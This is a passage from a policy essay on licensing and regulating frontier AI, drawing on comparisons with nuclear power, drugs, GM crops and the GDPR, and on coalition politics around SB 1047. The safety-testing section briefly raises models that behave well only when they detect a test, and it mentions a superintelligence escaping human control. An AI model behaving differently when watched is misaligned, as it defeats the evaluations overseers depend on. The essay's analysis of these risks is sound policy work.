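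A regulator would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering models with the same abilities. The 70-billion-parameter model would then need a licence, and so would many models from smaller companies. Better defences might make some of those abilities less dangerous by then, but the regulator would have to assess each ability separately.

Training compute also leaves out several things that make models more capable:

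- A model can work on a problem for longer, or as part of a team of models, and this uses compute after training has ended.
- Someone can find a better way to use an existing model. *Certified Safe* gives the example of prompting models to reason step by step, which improved all sufficiently capable models at once.
- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Larch's 10^27 model could help to produce a much smaller model that is below the line but has some of the same skills.
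- In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating the attempts takes compute that 6ND misses if D counts only the original training text.

A law can fix some of this by defining training broadly, as *Certified Safe* does when it counts later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. But no count of training compute can include what users discover afterwards, so a threshold is better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous.

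### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that AI should be regulated much as the FAA regulates aviation, with mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a release. This went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. A legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay explains who would have to comply.

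The framework covers only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Larch, with a model that took 10^26 operations to train and, say, $2 billion in annual AI revenue, would be covered. A laboratory with the same model, no sales and an $800 million annual research budget would be exempt, as would a company that earned $5 billion a year from chatbots built on other firms' models.

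The money tests spare small companies, but they could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and is trying to build superintelligence directly, if it spent no more than $1 billion a year on research. Staying within that limit might be hard at the frontier. The Sanders–Casar pause has no such exemption. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

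Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the most capable models and to unredacted reports, and would publish a review. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

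The framework does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, although Amodei compared his plan to aircraft certification. The agency could act if the developer failed to publish the required documents, chose an unsuitable evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic presented these powers as options, along with possible limits, such as making the agency sue the developer first and barring the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

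None of the listed remedies would stop a training run. If Larch published its reports on time and received a favourable review, it could train and release models as fast as it liked. The framework might catch a dangerous model, but it would slow AI much less than the licence in *Certified Safe*.

### Licensing by improvisation

The United States has already had something like a licensing system without a licensing law. When the White House intervened over the release of Mythos, it had no specific legal authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up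 to 30 days before wider release. The order made participation voluntary, as the law firm Cravath (2026) noted.

Later that month, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the country was operating "essentially a licensing regime" while denying it, and that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went.

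The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government approval of AI models, but it judged this system in some ways worse than a formal one. Under a statute, officials would have to publish a standard, give reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. A licensing law might therefore speed up some releases if it replaced sudden interventions with a predictable procedure, so people who support such a law because they want delay can't assume it would cause any.

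### China's filing rules

China has the closest thing to a national licence for AI models. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials review the filing, and the company waits for them to accept it before launching. An app built on a model that has already passed usually needs only a simpler registration with the regulator's provincial office.

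The technical standard for these assessments requires the developer to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but political content comes first, including anything contrary to "core socialist values".

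The system was still in force in 2026 and was more firmly established than in 2023. The testing requirements became a national standard in November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for support for AI research and closer monitoring of the risks. Neither change introduced a requirement to get a licence before training a model.

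The measures exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer their models to the Chinese public, and they contain no compute threshold. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. Regulators had accepted more than 600 services by November 2025. Chinese companies also make the world's most capable open models, as Kahn noted. China's experience suggests that a government can require approval for release without slowing research much, at least when the tests mainly cover what a model says.

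### Can a regulator test for safety?

Licensing requires a test, and nobody has agreed on one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to turn into workable rules. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI could cause harms no one has thought of. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour tend to look for failures they can already imagine, much as banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

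Testers can miss rare failures even when they know what to look for. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. A model that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail nearly 100,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and training might teach an advanced model to behave well only when it is being tested.

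The best reply comes from the history of drug approval. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Developers would spend more on producing good evidence of a model's safety if they couldn't sell the model without it. This seems right for misuse, where testers can measure how much a model helps someone attack a computer or make a weapon. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Khan found no accepted measure of loss of control in 2026.

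Licensing can slow AI even if there is no accepted test for whether a model is safe. If Larch must prove its model safe, the law works as a pause until such a test exists. If the agency must prove the model dangerous, Larch can go ahead. Safety advocates may be happy with a standard that no developer can meet yet, but many legislators who vote for licensing would expect companies to get licences.

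Expertise is also scarce. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even an established regulator can struggle to enforce its demands. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised. Stanford HAI preferred incident reporting and outside audits under government supervision, partly because they would not require the government to expand its capacity drastically.

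However, the government would have far fewer AI developers to examine than it has banks. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A few hundred good specialists might be enough, but hiring them would be difficult because the companies they would examine can pay much more.

### Open-weight models

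The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. This weakens a licence in several ways. Users can remove the safeguards that the regulator tested, and revoking the licence doesn't remove the copies they have already downloaded. Users can also modify the model, and Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified version becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

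A regulator could remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as a hostile user would, and test the model before anyone publishes it. Very capable models might rarely pass, and the licence would then amount to a ban on publishing them. The licence would bind only developers within the regulator's reach. In July 2026 Kahn thought some open model would probably be able to carry out hacks on its own, as Mythos could, within months.

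The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader argument about enforcement in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They wrote that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that falling costs would put powerful models within reach of too many people to police. The cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 15 months, which is slower than the more recent estimate for language models. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences would concentrate power in large firms.

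A frontier training run still needs a huge number of chips, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the owners of large data centres may be able to detect one even if the developer conceals it. Older abilities do become cheap, as Kapoor and Narayanan said, but the first dangerous model of a new kind would probably come from a large developer that a regulator can find. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a compute-based licence would "at most, buy a few years of time". They meant this as a criticism, but safety advocates who want time for alignment research would consider a few years a success.

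Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three complaints about extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of governance. A licence does the first two, but one that Congress created by statute would not bypass normal processes the way the improvised controls on Fable did.

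Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Fixing software flaws faster, for instance, protects people no matter who built the attacker's model or whether anyone licensed it. This gives resilience an advantage over licensing for open-weight models. But a government can do both, and Anthropic's framework includes a second part on resilience against biological and cyber attacks. Resilience is harder to define against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, the case that worries safety advocates most.

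## How much heavy regulation has slowed other technologies

Alexander's examples of industries stopped by regulation were nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Researchers have studied both, along with several other heavily regulated fields. To measure a rule's effect, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by comparing the regulated field with a similar one the rule didn't cover. They have mostly measured costs or counted products, because scientific progress is hard to measure. This makes the evidence less useful to people who want to delay superintelligence, since a law can keep a product off the market while the research behind it continues.

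### Nuclear power

American reactors became about ten times as expensive to build in two decades. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and as much as $11,000 for plants completed after 1979. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest, in 2010 dollars.

Meanwhile, the number of federal guides to acceptable nuclear plant design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already half built, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) by IFP, a Washington think tank. Workers then tore out finished work while engineers redrew the plans and other crews waited. The paperwork also grew, and at the Diablo Canyon plant in California it let builders trace each safety circuit to the crew that installed it and the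 reel its wire came from. Many manufacturers decided that nuclear-grade parts weren't worth the trouble, which left fewer suppliers and raised prices.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators tightened the rules again. Pielke reports figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) showing that the median reactor under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much and took 2.2 times as long to build as the median reactor completed earlier. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new rules, because by 1979 utilities had already finished the projects that went smoothly. A reactor begun in 1970 and still incomplete in 1979 was in trouble before the accident.

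The study covers 349 reactors in seven countries, and in the Breakthrough Institute's summary the United States is an outlier: costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, and fell in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that costs had risen almost everywhere since the 1970s, and that the South Korean figures came from the utility and were not independently audited. It also argues that leaving out interest is misleading, because interest is a large expense when construction takes a decade. If costs rose under many different regulators, American rules can't explain the whole American increase, though they may explain why it was so steep.

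*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard American plant into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of this by creating work for engineers and supervisors, but so did bad management. In a survey from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, largely because they were waiting for materials, tools or other crews.

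Eash-Gates and colleagues measured the role of safety rules more directly for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. IFP wrongly applies this 30% to whole plants, though the modelled work made up only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. IFP also cites a much higher estimate from 1980, that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

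While reactors were getting more expensive, utilities were losing their reason to build them. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?*). Over ten years, that is the difference between demand nearly doubling and growing by a third. Utilities that had planned for the faster growth ended up with far too many power stations, and around 1980 they also faced interest rates of about 20%. They cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40% came before the Three Mile Island accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013). The industry was therefore in decline before the rules of the 1980s, although regulation may still have contributed, because the number of regulatory guides was already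 growing quickly.

Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but nobody has managed to separate its effect from the effects of weak demand, costly loans and poor management. There is also much less evidence about nuclear research than about construction. Poberejsky concludes in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the Three Mile Island accident stifled innovation in nuclear physics too. That would be the combined effect of public fear, lost orders and new rules, so it can't show what rules alone would do.

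### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU has never banned genetically modified crops outright, although Alexander called its policy a ban. A company needs authorisation for each modified plant, and the EU authorised none from October 1998 to May 2004 because several governments refused to go ahead until it had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approval could still be slow after 2004. The German company BASF first applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato modified to produce starch for industry, and got permission in 2010. Two years later it stopped selling the potato and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina. European farmers now grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land.

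In 2003 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that applications for field trials of genetically modified crops had fallen by 76% since 1998, and about four in ten of the companies and institutes it surveyed had cancelled projects. Companies had little reason to develop seeds that European farmers couldn't plant. So a rule on products can slow applied research when the researchers depend on the local market.

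The main doubt is how much public opinion, rather than regulation, held back modified crops in Europe. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s because shoppers didn't want them, and BASF blamed consumers and farmers as well as politicians when it left. Without the approval rules, companies might still have sold few modified crops in Europe. Their research also continued in America, where they had customers, so the European rules slowed the technology much less worldwide than in Europe.

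### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Then thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA to approve it.

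In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how the 1962 amendments to US drug law affected the introduction of new drugs. He found that companies had introduced more than 40 drugs with a new active ingredient per year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 per year between 1963 and 1970. Using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, he estimated that introductions would have stayed near their old level without the amendments, so he attributed almost the whole fall to them.

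Later economists found this hard to accept, partly because introductions had peaked in the late 1950s, before the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If whatever caused the British fall had the same effect in America, regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two, meaning it roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. The comparison is imperfect because British companies also sold drugs in America and had to allow for American rules.

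Counting new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as penicillin. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found that about 1,050 didn't work. Some of the drugs that companies stopped introducing after 1962 would not have helped patients.

### Stem cells, small firms and phone apps

American stem-cell science provides the best test of whether a rule can slow research itself. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money for anything else. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's most important early papers. It used papers on RNA interference as a comparison, because scientists discovered this method of switching off genes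 at about the same time and the policy did not affect it. It also compared American authors with foreign ones.

Furman and colleagues found that American research building on the stem-cell discovery fell 35–40% short of what would be expected if it had grown as fast as research on RNA interference, mostly between 2001 and 2003. For example, if American researchers produced 100 papers a year building on each discovery before the policy, and the number then rose to 200 for RNA interference but only 125 for stem cells, the shortfall would be 37.5%. (These numbers are invented and leave out the foreign authors.) American output recovered between 2004 and 2007, as researchers at elite universities found other funding and some Americans worked with foreign partners who faced looser rules. The main doubt is whether stem-cell research would have grown as fast as research on RNA interference, which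 proved useful in almost every area of biology. But the policy took scientists by surprise, which makes it easier to separate its effect from what they were going to do anyway.

A restriction on public money would do little to slow frontier AI companies, which rely mostly on private investment. The recovery is more relevant to AI, because researchers who disagreed with the restriction on their funding, and whose field was attracting a lot of interest, got around much of it in about three years.

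Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied a milder burden. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, among other duties. Companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate than their size would predict, and their innovation increased less than other companies' when demand for their exports rose. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and leave the economy about 2% smaller after 20 years. The behaviour near the threshold is fairly convincing evidence that the rules reduce innovation, but the figure for the whole economy depends on a theoretical model.

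The study also found that the rules discouraged only incremental patents. Suppose a firm with 49 employees would have to spend €60,000 a year on the extra duties if it grew. An improvement worth €40,000 a year wouldn't justify hiring two more workers, but a breakthrough worth €1 million would. A frontier training run is more like the breakthrough, so a moderate compliance cost may not discourage it. Compute thresholds could still affect developers near them. A developer that planned to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations might use 9.9 × 10^24 instead to avoid the extra duties.

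The largest effect in these studies, and one of the least certain, comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut new app releases by 47%. Fewer successful apps appeared, as well as fewer failures, because developers can't predict which apps people will like.

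A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) attributed much of the fall to Google. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters afterwards, continuing an earlier decline. Apple's developers also had to obey the GDPR, so this doesn't show what would have happened without it, but it suggests that the law alone would not have removed a third of all apps. The law probably did have some effect. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

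### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a more direct test, because it covers the frontier models that worry safety advocates. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Larch's present model is above the Act's compute threshold, so to sell it in the EU, Larch would further have to test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and assess and reduce any serious risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

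These duties apply only to models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act exempts models built only for scientific research. Larch could probably avoid the duties by training its successor model in California and using it there for its own research. As a way to delay superintelligence, the Act therefore has the same weakness as a licence that covers only release.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They mostly govern how businesses use AI, so postponing them makes little difference to frontier research.

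Europeans have often had to wait longer than Americans for AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about six months after American ones. But the companies and regulators mostly cited privacy or competition law, and both delays came before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The delays show that European regulation as a whole can hold up launches, but they are little evidence of the Act's effect.

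There is even less evidence that the Act has slowed research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 and have since released much more capable ones. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went further than the law. The French developer Mistral signed, but joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, which suggests that its investors did not expect the Act to ruin it. Europe develops far fewer leading models than the United States or China, but it was already behind in 2024, before those duties began. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States that year, 15 from China and three from Europe.

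The evidence so far rules out a dramatic slowdown, but a small or moderate one would be hard to detect. The Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, so almost every leading American company is subject to it and few unaffected ones are left for comparison. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem when they studied the GDPR's effect on apps. Also, if the Act delayed each of Larch's models by two weeks while better chips and AI assistance saved two months, an observer would see only that Larch was getting faster.

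### What made the rules bite

People remember nuclear power and modified crops partly because those industries did so badly under regulation. Aircraft also need government approval, yet between 1950 and 1970 airlines went from propeller planes to the jumbo jet. Regulation seems to have done most damage where the industry was already vulnerable:

| | US nuclear power | Modified crops in the EU | Frontier AI |
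|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed sites | Yes, with construction often taking ten years or more | No | Data centres, but not the models |
| Few suppliers | Yes, for certified parts | A handful of large seed companies | Yes, especially for advanced chips |
| Weak demand | Yes, after 1973 | Yes, among shoppers | No |
| Easy substitutes | Coal and gas | Ordinary seed | Older models, for many uses |

A data centre is vulnerable to regulation in some of the same ways as a reactor. Neighbours can see it, its owner can't move it, and a new requirement halfway through construction could force builders to redo finished work. But a data centre takes about two years to build and a training run takes months, so regulators have less time to change the rules mid-project. Larch could also move a planned training run to another site, but nobody can move a half-built reactor.

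AI depends on even fewer suppliers than nuclear power did. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A government that controlled either could slow AI considerably. But nuclear suppliers became scarce by accident, when paperwork drove them out of a shrinking market. Ordinary AI regulation is unlikely to drive out chipmakers, because their customers want more chips than they can get.

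Demand is probably the most important difference between AI and nuclear power. If an AI company expected its next model to earn $300 million a month, it would pay $100 million for enough lawyers and testers to shorten a regulator's review by a month. A utility with too many power stations had no such reason to hurry, and often saved money by waiting. The same rule would therefore delay AI less than it delayed reactors, unless it required something money couldn't buy, such as a proof of safety that nobody knows how to produce.

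Substitutes make a restriction easier to tolerate. Americans still had electricity when utilities cancelled reactors, and Europeans still had food without modified crops. If a pause stopped Larch from training its successor, most of its customers could keep using the present model, so they might not object much at first. A ban on existing models would meet much more resistance, because many businesses depend on them. But substitutes can also help researchers avoid a rule. Stem-cell scientists replaced federal funding with private funding, and AI researchers who couldn't get permission for a larger training run could try to get more out of a smaller one.

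## Who joins the coalition and what each group wants

Safety advocates can't pass these rules by themselves. Many voters say they share the advocates' fear when pollsters ask about it, but few choose a candidate because of it, so a legislator who ignores safety advocates loses little. But unions and churches have members they can call on. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, represents about 15 million workers and has long experience getting them to vote.

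Safety advocates have few committed supporters, but they can offer money and technical knowledge in return. The Future of Life Institute received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021, according to *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article hostile to the institute.

### How different aims can produce one law

A coalition can form through logrolling, in which legislators trade support for each other's proposals. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 15 care most about superintelligence, 20 about jobs and 18 about children's safety. The other 47 vote against every new rule for AI companies. None of the three groups wants to antagonize the companies over another group's cause, so three separate bills would fail, but one bill containing all three rules would get 53 votes. If the members who care about jobs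 decide that the superintelligence rule would put their voters out of work, the bill drops to 33 votes. And if legislators vote on the rules one at a time, the group that wins first has less reason to help the others.

Groups can also want the same law for different reasons, without trading anything. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked having no legal competition for a day. The Baptists also gave politicians a respectable argument to use in public. Yandle thought regulation lasted longest when it had both kinds of supporter. Critics of AI regulation usually compare the biggest AI companies to the bootleggers, because strict rules could keep out smaller rivals.

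A data-centre moratorium can unite people in a similar way even if none of them is a bootlegger. A farmer may want to keep a huge building off the next field, while a safety advocate wants Larch to have fewer chips. They can campaign together until Larch moves the project to another state, which satisfies the farmer but delays Larch by a few months at most.

Groups can agree most easily on stopping something. A federal law normally has to get through the House, the Senate and the president. If a bill had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would become law about 22% of the time. Those odds help groups that want to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they also make it harder for the same groups to pass a federal law of their own.

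### What the partners want

The table simplifies, since each row covers organisations that disagree among themselves.

| Group | Harm it fears | Rules it wants | Would they slow frontier research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Lost jobs, lower pay, digital copies of performers | Consent for copies, human decisions at work | Very little |
| Civil-liberties and consumer groups | Surveillance, fraud, biased decisions on jobs, loans and housing | Audits, privacy rights, liability | Usually little, though strict data rights might |
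| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or emotional dependence | Tests before release, limits on products for children | They would delay some products |
| Churches | Damage to human dignity, family and faith; AI in weapons | Human control, limits on artificial companions | Only if they include a ban on superintelligence |
| Environmental and local campaigners | Pollution, electricity bills, loss of land | Data-centre moratoria, stricter reviews | Yes, after some years, if enough places adopt them |
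| Left-wing populists | Concentrated wealth and power | Pauses, bans, limits on large firms | Yes, in the case of a pause |
| Right-wing populists | Unaccountable technology firms, harm to families | State control, child protection, sometimes a superintelligence ban | Mainly through the ban |
| AI company employees | AI research that automates itself faster than people can control it | International means of pacing it | Yes, if governments used them |

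Most of these rules govern how people use AI and would affect research mainly by reducing companies' revenue. Suppose a ban on emotional chatbots for children cost Larch 3% of its $2 billion annual revenue, or $60 million. If Larch spends $3 billion a year on research, much of it investors' money, the ban would reduce that budget by 2% at most.

A right to delete personal data could slow AI more, perhaps by accident. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which many of these groups signed, says people should be able to delete their personal data from AI training sets and from inferences drawn from it. Developers have no easy and reliable way to remove one person's data from a finished model. If a court read the right strictly, Larch might have to retrain its model after a large batch of deletion requests. Alexander suggested in 2022 that rules on data ownership might slow AI, and privacy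 campaigners could help pass such rules without caring about superintelligence.

Some partners have moved towards the safety advocates' demands. Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns for safer online platforms, now wants auditors inside frontier companies and regulators with power to block dangerous models, according to its petition *Tell Congress*. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts that produced the Rome Declaration. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the organisers presented the meeting as an outgrowth of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The declaration called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Such a treaty would restrict military uses of AI but barely affect Larch's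 next training run.

### SB 1047 and the actors' union

The coalition faced an early test in California in 2024 over State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Alexander, who supported the bill, described the campaign on Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources who also supported it.

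Two of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice, were worried about catastrophe. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive non-profit that wants to spread AI's benefits widely. It contributed the proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics and others could train models. Alexander wrote that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the two sets of priorities, which looks like logrolling. CalCompute would, if anything, have sped up AI research a little.

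SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, also backed the bill. Alexander got the impression from its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that the union was worried about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and would support almost any law against AI. A later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, some of whom dismissed the catastrophic risk but supported the bill anyway.

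The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9. Both sides helped to word a poll that found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Alexander thought this was an excuse and blamed the veto on wealthy technology investors close to the governor.

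Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which restrict digital copies of performers. Those laws do nothing to slow frontier research, and the safety advocates got none of the rules they wanted. A governor who wants to look tough on AI can easily sign the rules that the safety advocates' coalition partners want and reject the ones that would slow research.

Investors apparently didn't expect SB 1047 to slow the industry much. A prediction market had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' shares by about a third of the loss investors expected from the law. Alexander noted that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5%, the same as the wider market. Investors therefore didn't expect a disaster for those companies, but they may have expected a modest loss. If they had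 expected the law to reduce the companies' value by 3%, the veto would have raised their shares by only about 1%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

The coalition's biggest victory was defeating a proposal that threatened almost all its members. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause covered laws on landlords' use of rent-setting software and on pornographic deepfakes, as well as any law on frontier models.

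More than 140 organisations signed a letter to Congress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They included the Service Employees International Union, Common Sense Media, Greenpeace USA, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a ministry of the United Church of Christ. Only a few signers, such as Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaign much on catastrophic risk. The letter is mostly about hiring, health care, housing and children, and briefly mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signers wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget but were united in opposing preemption.

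Conservatives objected too, often to protect the powers of the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the Heritage Foundation, which wanted states to remain free to curb big technology firms. The committee's companion list, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, adds the Teamsters union, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Anthropic's Amodei, who called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

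The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, by a single vote. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, and then abandoned the deal. The ban had more support among senators than the count suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Without the governors and Blackburn, the 140 organisations might well have failed, because most of them have little influence over Republican senators.

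Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill later in 2025 and failed again. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the industry still needed Congress to preempt them.

### Manifestos, an assembly and a threat to candidates

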